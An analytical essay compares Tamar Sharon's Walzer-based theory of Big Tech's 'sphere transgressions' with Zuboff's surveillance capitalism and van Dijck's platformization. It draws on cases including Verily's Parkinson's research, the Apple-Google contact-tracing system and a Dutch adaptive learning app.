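# Tamar Sharon's sphere transgressions compared with surveillance capitalism and platformization

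## How an advantage in technology becomes power elsewhere

The philosopher Tamar Sharon, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, uses the term "sphere transgression" for the illegitimate use of an advantage in one area of social life to gain influence in another. She applies it to large technology companies, chiefly Alphabet (Google's parent), Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, known together as Big Tech. She argues that their lead in digital technology may be fair, but that they do wrong when they turn it into power over health, education or politics, even if they breach no one's privacy. Her group also follows other companies, including Palantir and Huawei.

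Sharon developed the argument during a project on Big Tech in health research, which the European Research Council funded from 2019 to 2024. Her original proposal, available on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, treated the welfare of society as a more pressing question than individual privacy. She also doubted that giving people more control over their data would answer that question. Her team then studied cases including a hospital's partnership with an Alphabet company, medical researchers' use of Apple software, and the contact-tracing system that Apple and Google built during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2022 the team launched Sphere Transgression Watch, a website that tracks nine technology companies across different sectors.

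Two other accounts of these companies are better known. Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist, describes "surveillance capitalism", an economic order in which companies use human experience as raw material to predict and shape behaviour for profit. José van Dijck, a media scholar, studies "platformization", the spread of platforms' infrastructures, economic processes and rules into sectors and spheres of life. In *Sphere transgressions*, the editorial to a journal issue on the subject, Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2024) place both among studies of market and platform power and offer their own framework as an alternative.

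### Walzer's theory of justice

The framework adapts *Spheres of Justice*, a 1983 book by the American political philosopher Michael Walzer. Walzer starts from goods, which for him include medical care, money, public office, education and honour. People create these goods together and give them meanings, and he thinks that once we understand what a good means to the people who share it, we know how they ought to distribute it. These meanings vary between societies. *Walzer and Justice* (Reiner, 2025) repeats Walzer's example of bread, which may be food in one setting and the body of Christ in another.

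A sphere is an area of social life with its own goods and its own standard for distributing them. In medicine the standard is need, and in the market it is free exchange. Public offices should go to qualified people. In politics, citizens are equal and each has a vote, but beyond that, power goes to whoever persuades the most fellow citizens.

Walzer accepts the inequality that standards like these produce. Sick people get more medical care than healthy people, and a good speaker gets more political power than a bad one. He rejects what he calls simple equality, in which everyone holds the same amount of some important good, partly because it would not last. People would make different choices with their equal shares, and the state would have to keep intervening to restore the balance. Knoll (2019), in *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, quotes the passage where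 Walzer sets out his alternative, complex equality. Suppose voters choose citizen X over citizen Y for political office. The two are now unequal in politics, but not in general, so long as the office brings X no better medical care, no better school for the children and no business opportunities. A society has complex equality when this holds for every sphere.

Walzer objects to conversion, the use of an advantage in one sphere to gain goods or authority in another. A good is dominant if having it lets people command many other goods, and money is the main example in modern capitalist societies. Walzer's general rule is that nobody should receive a good merely because they possess another, without regard to the meaning of the good they receive. He is concerned more with people than with goods, because those who can turn one advantage into all the others become masters, and the rest have to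 defer to them. He calls this tyranny, by which he means dominance that ignores the boundaries between spheres and, at its worst, extends across all of them. He does not expect the same people to have the most success in every sphere if conversion stops, because there are many kinds of talent and no obvious reason why one group should have them all. Reiner notes that this is a wager, which Walzer acknowledges.

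One of Walzer's historical cases in *Spheres of Justice* is close to Sharon's subject. George Pullman, who manufactured railway cars, built a town around his factory and tried to control the lives of his workers, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin recounted in an April 1983 review of the book in The New York Review of Books. Walzer thought it was unjust for Pullman to use his commercial success to govern a town, though the success itself was not unjust.

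### From digital expertise to a say over medicine

Walzer wrote before the spread of the internet, so Stevens and colleagues add a digital sphere to his list. Its goods are digital products and expertise, and its standard for distributing them is a form of merit. The companies gained their large advantage in this sphere, at least at first, by working hard on hardware, software, cloud infrastructure and data analysis. Gaining an advantage this way does not cross a boundary between spheres.

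Meanwhile, the other spheres digitalize. Policymakers and managers look to digital technology to relieve staff shortages in hospitals and schools or to reduce the ecological footprint of farming. Because many sectors want the companies' digital expertise at the same time, it becomes a dominant good. Its holders can enter spheres where they had no standing before and gain influence over what people there do and why.

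A hospital that hires the best data analysts to analyse data is awarding the job on suitable grounds, so Walzer's rule gives no reason to object. Sharon (2021), in *From hostile worlds to multiple spheres*, locates the wrong later, when technical expertise comes to count as expertise in health and medicine. A company can then start its own research projects, which may displace research into diseases it finds less valuable. Sharon considered this perhaps the most dangerous conversion under way, because every sector that digitalizes has to depend on the few companies that can supply the technology.

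Stevens and colleagues call the resulting power illegitimate for two reasons. The companies may lack the medical, legal or teaching expertise that should guide decisions in the sphere, and they are not accountable as public bodies are. The lack of accountability is probably the stronger objection, because a company can hire experts. Sharon quotes physicians who held senior posts at Apple and at Verily, Alphabet's life-sciences company. Hiring physicians improves a company's judgement about medicine, but patients and voters still cannot remove or overrule its management.

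In *Digital Good*, Radboud University's summary of the project's results, Sharon's team concludes that blaming the companies and their profit motive is too simple, since policymakers and medical professionals welcome the companies' expertise and sometimes ask for it. Marthe Stevens and colleagues connect this demand with a wider belief that the public sector is bad at digitalization and that private firms should do it instead. They argue that researchers should examine the demand side as closely as the supply side. Stevens also interviewed medical researchers in the Netherlands and the United States who use ResearchKit, Apple's software for running studies on the iPhone. She found that they used various tactics to make do with the software, rather than simply welcoming or resisting it.

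An invitation does not make a conversion legitimate on Walzer's theory, just as a willing seller does not make it legitimate to buy a public office. But the institution that extends the invitation shares the responsibility, and a hospital board or ministry could often prevent a transgression by setting different terms.

### The Parkinson's research in Nijmegen

The Personalized Parkinson Project, one of the team's case studies, is a partnership between Verily and Radboud University Medical Center, the teaching hospital of Sharon's own university. Verily has the kind of advantage the argument describes. Its chief medical officer said the company contributes the tools and infrastructure that medicine needs to cope with fast-growing amounts of data. The medical researchers also gave Verily's expertise as a reason for working with it. In the study protocol, which Sharon quotes, they write that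 they expect Verily's "analytics capabilities" to help them answer questions of great scientific and clinical value.

Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google, is an example of the final step, from technical help to influence over the aims of research. Sharon observed in 2021 that Alphabet's interest in Parkinson's disease had coincided with Brin's discovery that he carries a hereditary form of it. Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2025), in *The Increasing Influence of Big Tech in Health and Medicine*, make the stronger claim that Brin's family history is the reason for the investment, which they say includes more than $1 billion in research funding. They worry that one powerful person's concerns will draw attention and money away from other needs, as other scholars have found that philanthropy can do in global health. They also acknowledge that Brin's interest may benefit public health.

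The case supports the earlier steps of the argument fairly well. A company with a lead in data analysis entered medical research, at least partly because researchers wanted that skill. The evidence for the last step is thinner. The two papers cite a blog post Brin wrote in 2008 and a magazine article from 2010 as evidence of his motive, but both are older than the Nijmegen project. They show that he had a personal interest, but not that it determined what Verily did in Nijmegen. Neither paper traces a research question there back to the company or identifies a disease that lost funding as a result.

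A further difficulty is that a shipping magnate with the same diagnosis could have paid $1 billion for the same research. That would be a conversion of wealth, the kind that already worried Walzer in 1983, whereas Sharon's distinctive claim is that digital expertise brings influence. Testing her claim in this case would require knowing, for example, whether the researchers changed their measurements or their questions to suit what Verily's technology could do.

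### Objections to the argument

Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that digital technology may be more accurately described as a layer running through all the spheres than as a separate sphere, since it turns up in health, education and politics. They leave the question open and defend the digital sphere as a heuristic, a simplification that lets them apply Walzer's theory to digitalization and Big Tech's expansion together and brings out risks that other approaches miss. Sharon took a similar view on a panel in Amsterdam in 2022. According to the UvA Institute for Advanced Study, which hosted the panel, she described spheres as a somewhat heuristic concept and said that a transgression should at least be a "red flag" for deeper investigation.

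Walzer's own views offer some further support for treating the digital as a sphere. He treats the market as a sphere even though money turns up everywhere, and he wants to limit what money can buy because it moves so easily between spheres. He also did not regard his list of spheres as closed. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in July 1983, he wrote that we have to find the spheres of a particular society by investigation and interpretation, and that their boundaries may change over time. However, if the digital sphere is a heuristic, it can raise a red flag, which is a reason to look more closely, but it cannot by itself show that power gained in this way is illegitimate, as Stevens and colleagues hold. To show that, somebody has to look at the sphere the company has entered and work out what it has gained there and why it should not have it.

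Another objection is that the companies did not earn their lead. Stevens and colleagues concede much of this in a note. They write that the companies' success has also come from manipulative and unlawful dealings with customers, from subsidizing business models that at first made no profit, and from buying up smaller firms to eliminate competition. They reply that one can still see the success as mainly merit-based, and that many people do. This is a weak defence, because shared beliefs in Walzer's theory determine the standard for a sphere, not whether a particular company has met it.

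Sharon's argument does not depend on the premise that Big Tech's lead in technology is fair, though. The wrong is in converting that lead into power elsewhere, and a company that gained its lead by cheating has no better claim to direct medical research than one that gained it honestly. If the lead is unfair, that is a second wrong. Granting that it is fair makes the argument clearer because it rules out the reply that the only thing wrong with Big Tech is how it grew.

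It is less clear why merit should be the standard. Companies sell most digital products, and Walzer's standard for things on sale is free exchange. On that reading, the digital sphere is only part of the market, and Sharon has described the familiar problem of wealth crossing boundaries between spheres. Stevens and colleagues would answer that institutions seek out these companies for their know-how as well as their capital or market position. The Nijmegen protocol partly supports this. In practice, the companies have both advantages, and it will often be hard to tell which one gave them power in other spheres.

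The most serious objection is to Walzer's theory itself. In his New York Review of Books piece, Dworkin argued that people in a society like the United States do not share the meanings Walzer relies on. Americans use taxes to pay for some medical care for the old and the poor, but they also let the rich buy much better care, so it is unclear whether medicine belongs to the sphere of need or to the market. Dworkin wrote that if people disagree, there is no shared meaning to consult, and Walzer can tell them nothing about what justice requires.

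Walzer answered in his letter that most such disagreements take place within a tradition and presuppose it. Both sides in the dispute over affirmative action, for instance, accept that jobs should have something to do with talent and performance. He added that some interpretations of a tradition are better than others, and compared the task of interpreting one with that of a judge in a hard case, who looks for the principles behind existing law. He took this picture of the judge from Dworkin's own legal theory. Dworkin replied in the same issue that when several interpretations fit the record, his judge chooses the one closest to what abstract justice would require. If Walzer did the same, he would be relying on a standard outside the tradition, which he had set out to avoid.

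In a more recent defence, Reiner argues that Walzer claimed Americans share a commitment to health and long life, not that they agree on a health policy. On Walzer's account, distribution by need follows from that commitment. An opponent must therefore either deny the commitment or show that selling medical care is compatible with it. This usefully narrows the dispute, but Dworkin could take the second option, since a country might value long life and still guarantee only a basic level of care.

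The record of medicine since 1983 gives some support to each side. In *Defending the Medical Sphere*, Trappenburg (2025) argues that Walzer's book was valuable for defending shared understandings during marketization from the 1980s to the early 2000s. Care according to need survived as a criterion, but professional norms such as the rule that doctors should not advertise were lost. People can evidently keep a boundary under strong pressure. But a sphere may keep its standard of distribution and still change in other ways, and Trappenburg concludes that spheres involve more than distribution.

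That conclusion matters for Sharon, who is only partly concerned with who receives care. Nobody in the Parkinson's case has shown that a patient went without treatment. The complaint is about who decides what medical research is for, and shared meanings are much less settled for research than for treatment. Some people would direct research money to the diseases that cause the most suffering, others to the most promising science, and many charities let their donors choose. Without an agreed standard, it is hard to show that Alphabet's interest in Parkinson's violates one. Critics can still object to how the choice was made. Walzer held that when members of a society disagree about the meaning of a good, the society owes them ways to express the disagreement and some means of adjudicating it, and a company that sets research priorities on its own provides neither.

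## Why the harm is not mainly the taking of data

The contact-tracing system that Apple and Google built in 2020 is a better test of Sharon's argument than the Parkinson's project, because the companies set a condition that several governments tried and failed to change. Many privacy experts also approved of the system, so we can ask whether anything is still wrong when privacy concerns are mostly settled. Sharon (2020) argued in *Blind-sided by privacy?* that a good deal is still wrong, because a sphere transgression can happen "in perfectly privacy-friendly ways".

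### How the companies settled the design

Contact tracing means finding and warning the people an infected person may have infected. Health workers usually do this by interview, but early in the pandemic, governments wanted to use phones for part of the work. In the Bluetooth designs that many European governments favoured, each phone broadcasts random numbers and records the numbers it receives from phones nearby. In a centralized design, phones send these records to a database run by a health authority, which works out whom to alert. In a decentralized design, the records stay on the phones, and each phone works out whether it has been near an infected person's phone.

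Most privacy experts preferred the decentralized design. They feared that governments would find other uses for a central database, such as deciding who could go back to work, and they remembered that surveillance powers introduced after September 11, 2001 had outlasted the emergency. In early April 2020, a group of European academics published a decentralized protocol called DP-3T, opposing a larger European consortium that backed a centralized one.

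On April 10, Apple and Google announced a system much like DP-3T. It was an interface in the phones' software that health authorities could build apps on. It used no location data, changed each phone's random number every 10 to 20 minutes, and asked for consent before a phone reported a positive test. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, wrote that it seemed to "tick the right boxes". One privacy consultant called the companies "the most efficient privacy regulators in the world".

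Apple and Google opened the interface only to decentralized apps. They could enforce this because they control the operating systems of nearly all smartphones. Zuboff (2022) explains in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* that an app could not keep Bluetooth running properly in the background without the companies' cooperation. She also interviewed officials and data scientists about what followed. Ministers from France, Germany, Italy and Spain jointly asked Apple to adapt its system to their needs, and Apple refused.

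France went ahead with a centralized app anyway. It did not work fully with the phones or with other countries' apps, and fewer people used it than the government had hoped. Germany dropped its centralized plan after criticism from privacy experts and civil liberties groups, and because it wanted an app that would be ready quickly and work across borders. Latvia adopted the Apple and Google system, but a government representative said the talks had run into "a Silicon Valley-built brick wall". Norway launched its own app but withdrew it in June after technical problems and complaints that it collected too much data. Britain negotiated without success, pressed on with a centralized app, and switched to the Apple and Google system in mid-June for similar reasons.

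Kraaijeveld and Sharon write that Germany, Norway and Britain had to redesign their centralized apps to work with Apple and Google. This is true but leaves out that critics in all three countries objected to the centralized apps on privacy grounds. The European Parliament had also called for decentralized storage on April 17, so the companies were siding with one elected body against several elected governments. Still, the case shows that a government that wanted a centralized app even after hearing the critics could not have one that worked properly on most phones.

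### The harms Sharon finds

Sharon finds two conversions here. In the first, the companies turn digital expertise into influence over public health, and the main harm is that they crowd out the expertise of epidemiologists. A Bluetooth signal can travel up to 30 metres and pass through walls, so a phone may record a "contact" that has no medical significance. A human tracer asks where two people met, for how long and what they were doing. Tracers also win people's trust and check that they have enough food and help with their children to get through a 14-day quarantine.

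Some public health experts wanted a centralized design for medical reasons. Staff could supervise the data and warn only people who had been in significant contact with an infected person, since too many false alarms would teach people to ignore the warnings. Sharon argues that this medical case was overlooked because people came to equate "centralized" with government surveillance. She also expects health services to depend more on the companies and to drift towards their values.

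Much of the first harm, though, comes from automation rather than from Apple and Google. A health ministry's own Bluetooth app would estimate distance just as badly. The companies' contribution was to rule out central supervision, and it is hard to know how much harm that did. Zuboff cites a 2021 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that 26 of 56 American states and territories had deployed apps using the system, with limited evidence that the apps slowed the disease. State officials could not measure the effect because the design gave them no data. This supports the complaint that the design deprived public health authorities of information, but it does not show that a centralized app would have saved more lives.

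The second conversion is into politics. Apple and Google decided which contact-tracing apps could exist and how governments could use them, although they were unelected and no parliament could remove them. Sharon adds that when companies provide essential services as a favour, citizens owe gratitude for things they should be able to claim by right. In 2020 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that Americans should "be a little more grateful" to technology companies. A donor can also withdraw a gift at any time, and the public has little say in what it is for. Sharon worries most that such power will accumulate across spheres until it becomes what Walzer calls tyranny.

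Apple and Google had a good reason for their condition. The DP-3T researchers wanted a design that would be safe even under governments that don't respect rights well, and companies that give one government access to such data will find it harder to refuse the next. But having a good reason for a decision does not entitle a company to make it, so Sharon's complaint stands even if the decentralized design was the right one. It is less clear which public body should have decided instead, since the same operating systems run in countries whose governments disagreed.

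### What theories of privacy can see

Jeroen van den Hoven, a Dutch philosopher, and Helen Nissenbaum, an American scholar of information ethics, applied Walzer to digital technology before Sharon did, he in 1997 and she in her 2010 book on privacy. Both argue that information from one sphere, or "context" in Nissenbaum's terms, should not carry over into another. Stevens and colleagues say that these writers mainly track the movement of data, whereas they themselves track actors, meaning the companies that enter new spheres and gain power there.

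Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the context it comes from. Vitak and Zimmer (2020) explain in *More Than Just Privacy* that judging this requires looking at the context, who sends and receives the information, the type of information, and the "transmission principles", such as confidentiality or consent. Someone who happily shares heart-rate data with a doctor may reasonably object if an employer gets it, because the recipient has changed. A company could violate the norms for sharing such data without gaining any influence over medicine.

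Vitak and Zimmer applied Nissenbaum's theory to the Apple and Google system and found the information flows acceptable, because the system collected no location data, sent no contact records to a central database and limited who could see what. But they point out that this is only the first step. Nissenbaum also asks how a new practice affects power structures, justice and democracy, so her theory can address Sharon's concern. At this second step, Vitak and Zimmer worry that the system will make people accept more intrusive health surveillance later. They mention the companies' resistance to government pressure as a point in the companies' favour, while Sharon treats it as a central part of the problem. They probably differ because people who start by analysing a flow of information tend to look for harms that further flows might cause.

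Some privacy experts would reject Sharon's premise that the system was good for privacy. Jaap-Henk Hoepman, a Dutch computer scientist, warned in April 2020 that building contact tracing into the operating system creates a dormant capacity for mass surveillance under the companies' control. By Sharon's account, he also thought that someone could easily make the system centralized, and that malicious apps might learn whom an infected person had met. Two Swiss researchers whom Zuboff cites, Serge Vaudenay and Martin Vuagnoux, later found privacy weaknesses in Switzerland's app. Sharon acknowledges Hoepman's objections but replies that the system would be open to objection even if the companies had protected privacy perfectly. Her reply is enough to defend her theory, but the privacy objections make contact tracing a weaker example of a harm with no privacy problem in it.

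The philosopher Carissa Véliz offers a broader reply in *Privacy Is Power* (2020), arguing that personal data give their holders power over other people, so protecting privacy limits power and is not just a matter of individual preference. If she is right, privacy is not a narrow concern. But in this case Apple and Google's power over governments came from their operating systems, and they exercised it while declining to collect the contact data. In *Thinking beyond privacy*, a 2022 interview with Riemens, Sharon suggested that privacy can work as a smokescreen. The companies gave up access to the data and became indispensable partners for the health sector.

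### Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism

Data is only the starting point of Zuboff's (2019) theory of surveillance capitalism, which she traces to the early years of Google. The company logged people's searches and at first used the logs only to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash, investors wanted revenue, and in 2001 Google began using the logs to match advertisements to users. Human experience, recorded as data, had become a raw material. Zuboff calls the data that a company does not need to improve its service "behavioural surplus".

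Companies process this surplus into "prediction products", or calculations of what people will do. The first successful one estimated how likely a user was to click on an advertisement. Companies sell these predictions to advertisers and other businesses in what Zuboff calls behavioural futures markets. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

Predictions improve with more data, so companies extend collection from the web to homes and cars. Amazon, for example, has put its Alexa assistant into door locks and thermostats. Eventually the companies learn to shape behaviour as well as predict it. Zuboff calls this stage "remote behavioral actuation" in her 2022 article and uses Donald Trump's 2016 election campaign as an example.

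Zuboff thinks this process redistributes privacy rather than eroding it, because companies take over the right to decide what to disclose and keep their own operations secret. *Caveat Usor* describes surveillance capitalism as "epistemic inequality" (inequality in knowledge). In her 2022 article, Zuboff asks who knows, who decides who knows, and who decides who decides. She argues that companies no one elected now control the answers, and that their growing powers dissolve the distinctions between economic, political and social power. This comes close to Walzer's idea of tyranny, although her reasoning is different.

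"Data collection" is therefore too narrow a summary of Zuboff's argument, and Sharon's brief references understate it. Sharon's 2021 article cites Zuboff's 2019 book for the worry that companies will share personal data with advertisers, insurers or employers, and again among works that object to companies turning personal data into profit. The 2024 editorial groups Zuboff with studies of market and platform power, which fits her argument better but still leaves out much of what she says about knowledge and democracy.

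### Is the market the only threat?

Sharon's main objection to this group of theories is that they divide life into only two worlds, market and non-market. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer used the term "hostile worlds" for the view that the two are separate and that contact with the market corrupts non-market life. Sharon finds this view in much criticism of technology companies, and to some extent in Walzer. She thinks it is useful because it directs attention to fairness and democratic control as well as privacy. However, critics who look only for the market's influence may miss values that come from elsewhere.

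Her evidence is how people justify the companies' work in health. Sumbul Desai, Apple's vice president of health, spoke of "democratizing" information when Apple added a heart monitor to its watch. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google's AI company DeepMind, argued that society needs much better technology because human behaviour will not improve fast enough. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said of the ResearchKit software that "There's no business model there" and that Apple made it because it would be good for society. People outside the companies say similar things. A physician welcomed Amazon's interest in elderly care because he thought the field was "ripe for disruption".

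Sharon interprets these statements with a theory from the French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot, who studied how people justify themselves in disputes. They identified several "orders of worth", each with its own idea of the common good. The industrial order is based on efficiency and professional competence, the civic order on equality and participation, and the project order on innovation. The market is another of these orders. Sharon adds a "vitalist" order, in which health is the highest good. The theory describes such justifications but does not evaluate them, so she uses Walzer to ask which of them belong in a given sphere.

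Sharon's approach lets her find dangers in values that most critics of the market admire. If the civic order dominates medicine, patients gain a greater say, but sharing their data may become a moral duty, and doctors may forget their older obligation to watch over vulnerable people. The vitalist order could justify constant monitoring to improve health.

Sharon cautions that interviews and promotional material do not reveal anyone's real motives, and that companies may do something very different from what they say. But she argues that such statements still influence which technologies get built, and that people with no stake in the companies make them too. The second point would be more convincing with better examples. One of the outsiders she cites, a Duke University scientist who praised ResearchKit, appears on Apple's website. Cook's remark also proves little, because the studies run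 on iPhones and giving the software away can still help Apple sell them.

Sharon and Zuboff both quote another remark by Cook about Apple's work in health: "We are taking what has been with the institution and empowering the individual." Sharon classes it as a civic justification. Zuboff reads it as an announcement that Apple intends to take over the functions of public institutions under the pretext of empowering people. The remark fits both readings, so this kind of evidence cannot decide between the two theories.

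Stevens and colleagues have a stronger argument, which does not depend on what anyone says. When hospitals moved to digital patient records, doctors and nurses had to collect and process different kinds of data, which changed their work whether or not anyone sold the data. Zuboff insists that economic logic directs technology ("technology is the puppet"), but Stevens and colleagues think technology brings values of its own, such as efficiency and standardization. If a non-profit public system changes medical care in the same way as a commercial one, the market cannot fully explain the change.

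### Two explanations of the same episode

Zuboff's 2022 article discusses the contact-tracing episode at length and places it in the fourth and latest stage of surveillance capitalism, "systemic dominance", in which companies use their control of digital infrastructure to make governments do what they want. Like Sharon, she argues that the companies had no right to decide and that the debate about privacy helped them. In her account, democracies had failed for two decades to protect people from surveillance, so many citizens did not trust their own governments with the data, and Apple and Google took advantage of that distrust.

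Sharon and Zuboff disagree about where the companies' power came from. Sharon says they gained it by converting a legitimate lead in digital expertise. Zuboff thinks their position was illegitimate from the start, because it rests on what she calls the theft of human experience. Her remedy is to abolish the secret, large-scale extraction of data, on which she believes all the later harms depend.

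Neither explanation fits the episode perfectly. European academics had the expertise to design a contact-tracing protocol, and Apple and Google adopted most of their ideas, but the academics did not control the phones. Sharon's theory can account for this, since the digital sphere covers products as well as expertise, but in this case the companies' power came mostly from their products. Zuboff's emphasis on infrastructure is more accurate here. One data scientist told her, "The owner of the OS is the Emperor", referring to the operating system.

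Zuboff's account of how the companies came to own that infrastructure is less convincing, at least for Apple, which built its position largely by selling devices. She would say that Apple belongs to a wider economic order that runs on extracted data. Even so, a ban on secretly extracting data would have left Apple in control of the iPhone in April 2020, and free to refuse the four governments.

### When a company collects no personal data

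Suppose a hospital buys software from a company to rank patients by urgency. The software runs only on the hospital's computers and sends nothing back to the company. Someone applying contextual integrity would find no new recipient of patient data and probably no violation. On Véliz's view, the company gains no power because it holds no data.

On Zuboff's theory, the company has no surplus to sell and so no prediction product. She might suspect that it will start collecting data in a later update, as she suspects the phone operating systems will. If it never does, and just charges for the software, her theory gives little reason to object, unless the company already has the kind of control over infrastructure that Apple and Google had.

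A hospital might use a company's software to rank patients for care. In Sharon's theory, whether this is a sphere transgression depends on who controls the ranking. If doctors set the criteria and can change them, the company has supplied a tool. If the company sets the criteria and the hospital has to accept them, the company has gained authority over who receives care first, which is a transgression even if no data leaves the hospital. An investigator could find out which is the case by reading the contract and asking the doctors what happens when they disagree with the software.

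## Where platformization agrees and where it differs

The hospital in that example is unusual, because much of the software that hospitals and schools buy now runs on a technology company's computers and relies on services from several other companies. Van Dijck studies this kind of dependence in her work on platformization. She set out the theory with Thomas Poell and Martijn de Waal in *The Platform Society* (2018), which covers news, urban transport, health care and education.

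### How platforms enter a sector

*Platformisation* (Poell, Nieborg and van Dijck, 2019) defines a platform as a programmable digital infrastructure that shapes dealings between users and outside businesses, such as app developers, and that depends on collecting and processing data. As platforms spread into a sector, people reorganize their habits around them.

*The Platform Society* describes three mechanisms behind platformization. "Datafication" means turning activities into data, including many that nobody used to measure. "Commodification" means turning activities, ideas and data into things that companies can trade. "Selection" means steering what people see and do through rankings, recommendations and moderation. A sleep-tracking app could involve all three if it records how people sleep, its owner sells advertisements based on those records, and it recommends some treatments over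 others.

Poell and colleagues use app stores as their main example. Apple decides which apps its store carries and also sets technical standards. Its HealthKit software gives developers a central place to keep health and fitness data, and developers who use it accept Apple's view of what counts as health data. Apple gains this influence even if nobody sells the data, so the example would fit easily into one of Sharon's papers.

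*The Platform Society* also separates infrastructural platforms, such as search engines, app stores and cloud computing, from sectoral platforms, which serve a single field such as education. The largest American companies own most of the infrastructural platforms, on which the sectoral ones depend. Van Dijck (2021) refined this account in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, which compares the whole system to a tree. The roots are cables, data centres and other basic equipment, and the branches are sectors such as health and education. The trunk consists of services that connect the two, including logins, payments, search and app stores. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft dominate the trunk, and public and non-profit organizations are almost absent from it.

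These companies gain power partly through vertical integration, or joining services at different levels of the tree. Google's software for primary schools comes on Chromebook laptops with Google's search, login and email, so data that pupils produce in a public school flow into a private company's system. Van Dijck calls it "infrastructuralization" when so many people use a service that others cannot easily do without it, as with Facebook and its more than two billion users.

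She adds "cross-sectorization", in which a company enters several sectors and can combine what it learns in each. In 2018 Amazon released software for searching medical records and bought PillPack, an online pharmacy. It also set up Haven, a health venture with two other companies, to serve 1.2 million employees. Haven closed in 2021, so even a company with Amazon's advantages can fail in a new sector.

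In *Governing Trust in European Platform Societies*, van Dijck (2022) argues that the dominance of a few American and Chinese companies compromises public values online, including privacy, security, tolerance, fairness, equality and autonomy. She grants that public values never prevailed over commercial ones in capitalist societies, but she thinks platformization threatens them in new ways.

### What Sharon's group objects to

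Sharon discusses van Dijck only briefly. Her 2021 article cites *The Platform Society* for its concern about corporate power in public sectors, and treats it as an example of the hostile worlds view of markets. The article also reports the book's point that health platforms make a "double promise" of personalized solutions for the user and a contribution to research that benefits everyone. The 2024 editorial makes two objections to studies of platform power, including van Dijck's.

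Stevens and colleagues use digital patient records to illustrate the objection that a focus on buying and selling can hide what digitalization does by itself. This objection is stronger against Zuboff than against van Dijck, who treats datafication and commodification as separate mechanisms and can therefore describe what happened to the records as datafication. She would still have little to say about a hospital that built its own record system and kept it off any platform.

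But that hospital is a problem for Sharon's theory too. Some of the research that Stevens and colleagues cite on patient records dates from 1998, the year Google was founded. No technology company had to gain authority over medicine for the records to change doctors' work, and if nobody converted an advantage, there was no sphere transgression. The values that come with digital technology may well change medicine, but Walzer's complaint is about people who hold power they should not have.

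The editorial's other objection is that companies also gain influence outside platforms. Google gives some schools the title "Google Reference School" for "outstanding" use of its educational technology, and it trains teachers to make the most of its tools as they "redefine learning". Stevens and colleagues take this as evidence that technology companies increasingly influence what schools teach and how students learn. The title and the training show that Google wants schools to change how they teach, but the editorial does not identify a lesson or curriculum that changed as a result.

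These are also poor examples of influence beyond platforms, because a school earns the title by using Google's products and the courses teach people to use them. Poell and colleagues' definition already covers people who reorganize their work around a platform. Brin's funding of Parkinson's research is a better example because it needed no platform, although the influence there came from money.

### Whether Walzer adds a standard

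Van Dijck could reply that she already studies most of what Sharon describes. Cross-sectorization is very close to the movement of companies from the digital sphere into other spheres. The public values she considers go well beyond privacy and fair competition, and some are specific to one sector. In *Governed by Edtech*, Kerssens and van Dijck (2022) treat pedagogical autonomy as a key public value in schools and argue that platforms challenge both schools' institutional independence and teachers' professional independence. Sharon and van Dijck therefore seem to disagree more about why the companies' actions are wrong than about what the companies are doing.

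A list of public values does not settle what to do when they conflict, or who should decide. Apple and Google's contact-tracing system protected privacy but reduced governments' control over public health. Someone who values both privacy and government control needs a further reason to say that the companies had no right to make that choice. Walzer provides one, since on his account being good at making phones does not entitle anyone to authority over public health.

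Van Dijck could add democratic control to her list and then reach the same verdict on contact tracing. She already complains that technology companies now have more influence over civic life than elected governments. Walzer's advantage is that he explains why success in their own field doesn't entitle the companies to power in others, which matters because many people think it does.

However, Walzer's rule only excludes people. It implies that skill with software gives Google no claim to shape a curriculum, but it does not settle whether teachers, parents or the education ministry should shape it. His standards for distributing education are not much help either, because they concern who gets which schooling. Pedagogical autonomy is a more definite answer, though van Dijck would have to defend it against parents and governments who also want a say. Walzer's rule also misses some wrongs. A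 social network that is careless with its users' messages fails to protect their privacy, even though it has not gained authority over another sphere.

Van Dijck's theory also has an advantage when several companies share power, because she thinks power lies in the system of connected platforms more than in any one company. Apple's iCloud storage service relies on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud computing, and Facebook needs Apple and Google to distribute its apps. A school could depend on all of these companies without any of them having much influence over its teaching. Sharon's approach, which follows particular companies into new spheres, could easily miss this dependence.

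### The Bingel app in Dutch schools

Kerssens and van Dijck (2023) try to use both theories in *Transgressing local, national, global spheres*, published in the journal issue that Sharon's group edited. They examine Bingel, a learning app for Dutch primary schools that the Dutch educational publisher Malmberg launched in 2019. Bingel adapts exercises to each pupil using technology from Knewton, an American company that Malmberg's Finnish owner, Sanoma, had hired in 2014.

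Malmberg first had to fit its lessons into Knewton's "knowledge graph", a map of which exercises teach or test which concepts. Knewton's software then estimated how well each pupil had mastered a concept, recommended what to do next and helped teachers see who was struggling. Knewton ran on Amazon's cloud, using at least 1,000 virtual servers. Teachers saw an app from a publisher they trusted and knew almost nothing about how Knewton handled the data or made money.

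Kerssens and van Dijck argue that Bingel crossed the boundary between public education and private business because data from schools became a corporate asset. Knewton's former chief executive said he wanted to create "the world's most valuable repository on how people learn". Kerssens and van Dijck also trace a shift between local, national and global levels. Teachers, pupils and national professional organizations used to set standards for learning through their dealings with each other, whereas an adaptive system draws on data from large numbers of pupils in different countries. The Cloud Act, a 2018 American law, can also give US agencies access to data that American companies store in Europe.

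Walzer has a reason to care about data moving between countries, even though this is not a conversion between spheres. He thinks the members of a society together give goods their meaning. If expectations of what a Dutch nine-year-old should be able to do are based partly on data from pupils abroad, Dutch teachers and parents have less control over what counts as doing well at school.

Kerssens and van Dijck adopt Sharon's term more than her argument. They attribute to her the idea of an "uncomfortable merging" of the market and health, but in her 2021 article that phrase describes the view she goes on to criticize. Their own objection is largely that a public sector has become part of a market. That objection is less convincing for Dutch teaching materials, which commercial publishers were already selling in the nineteenth century.

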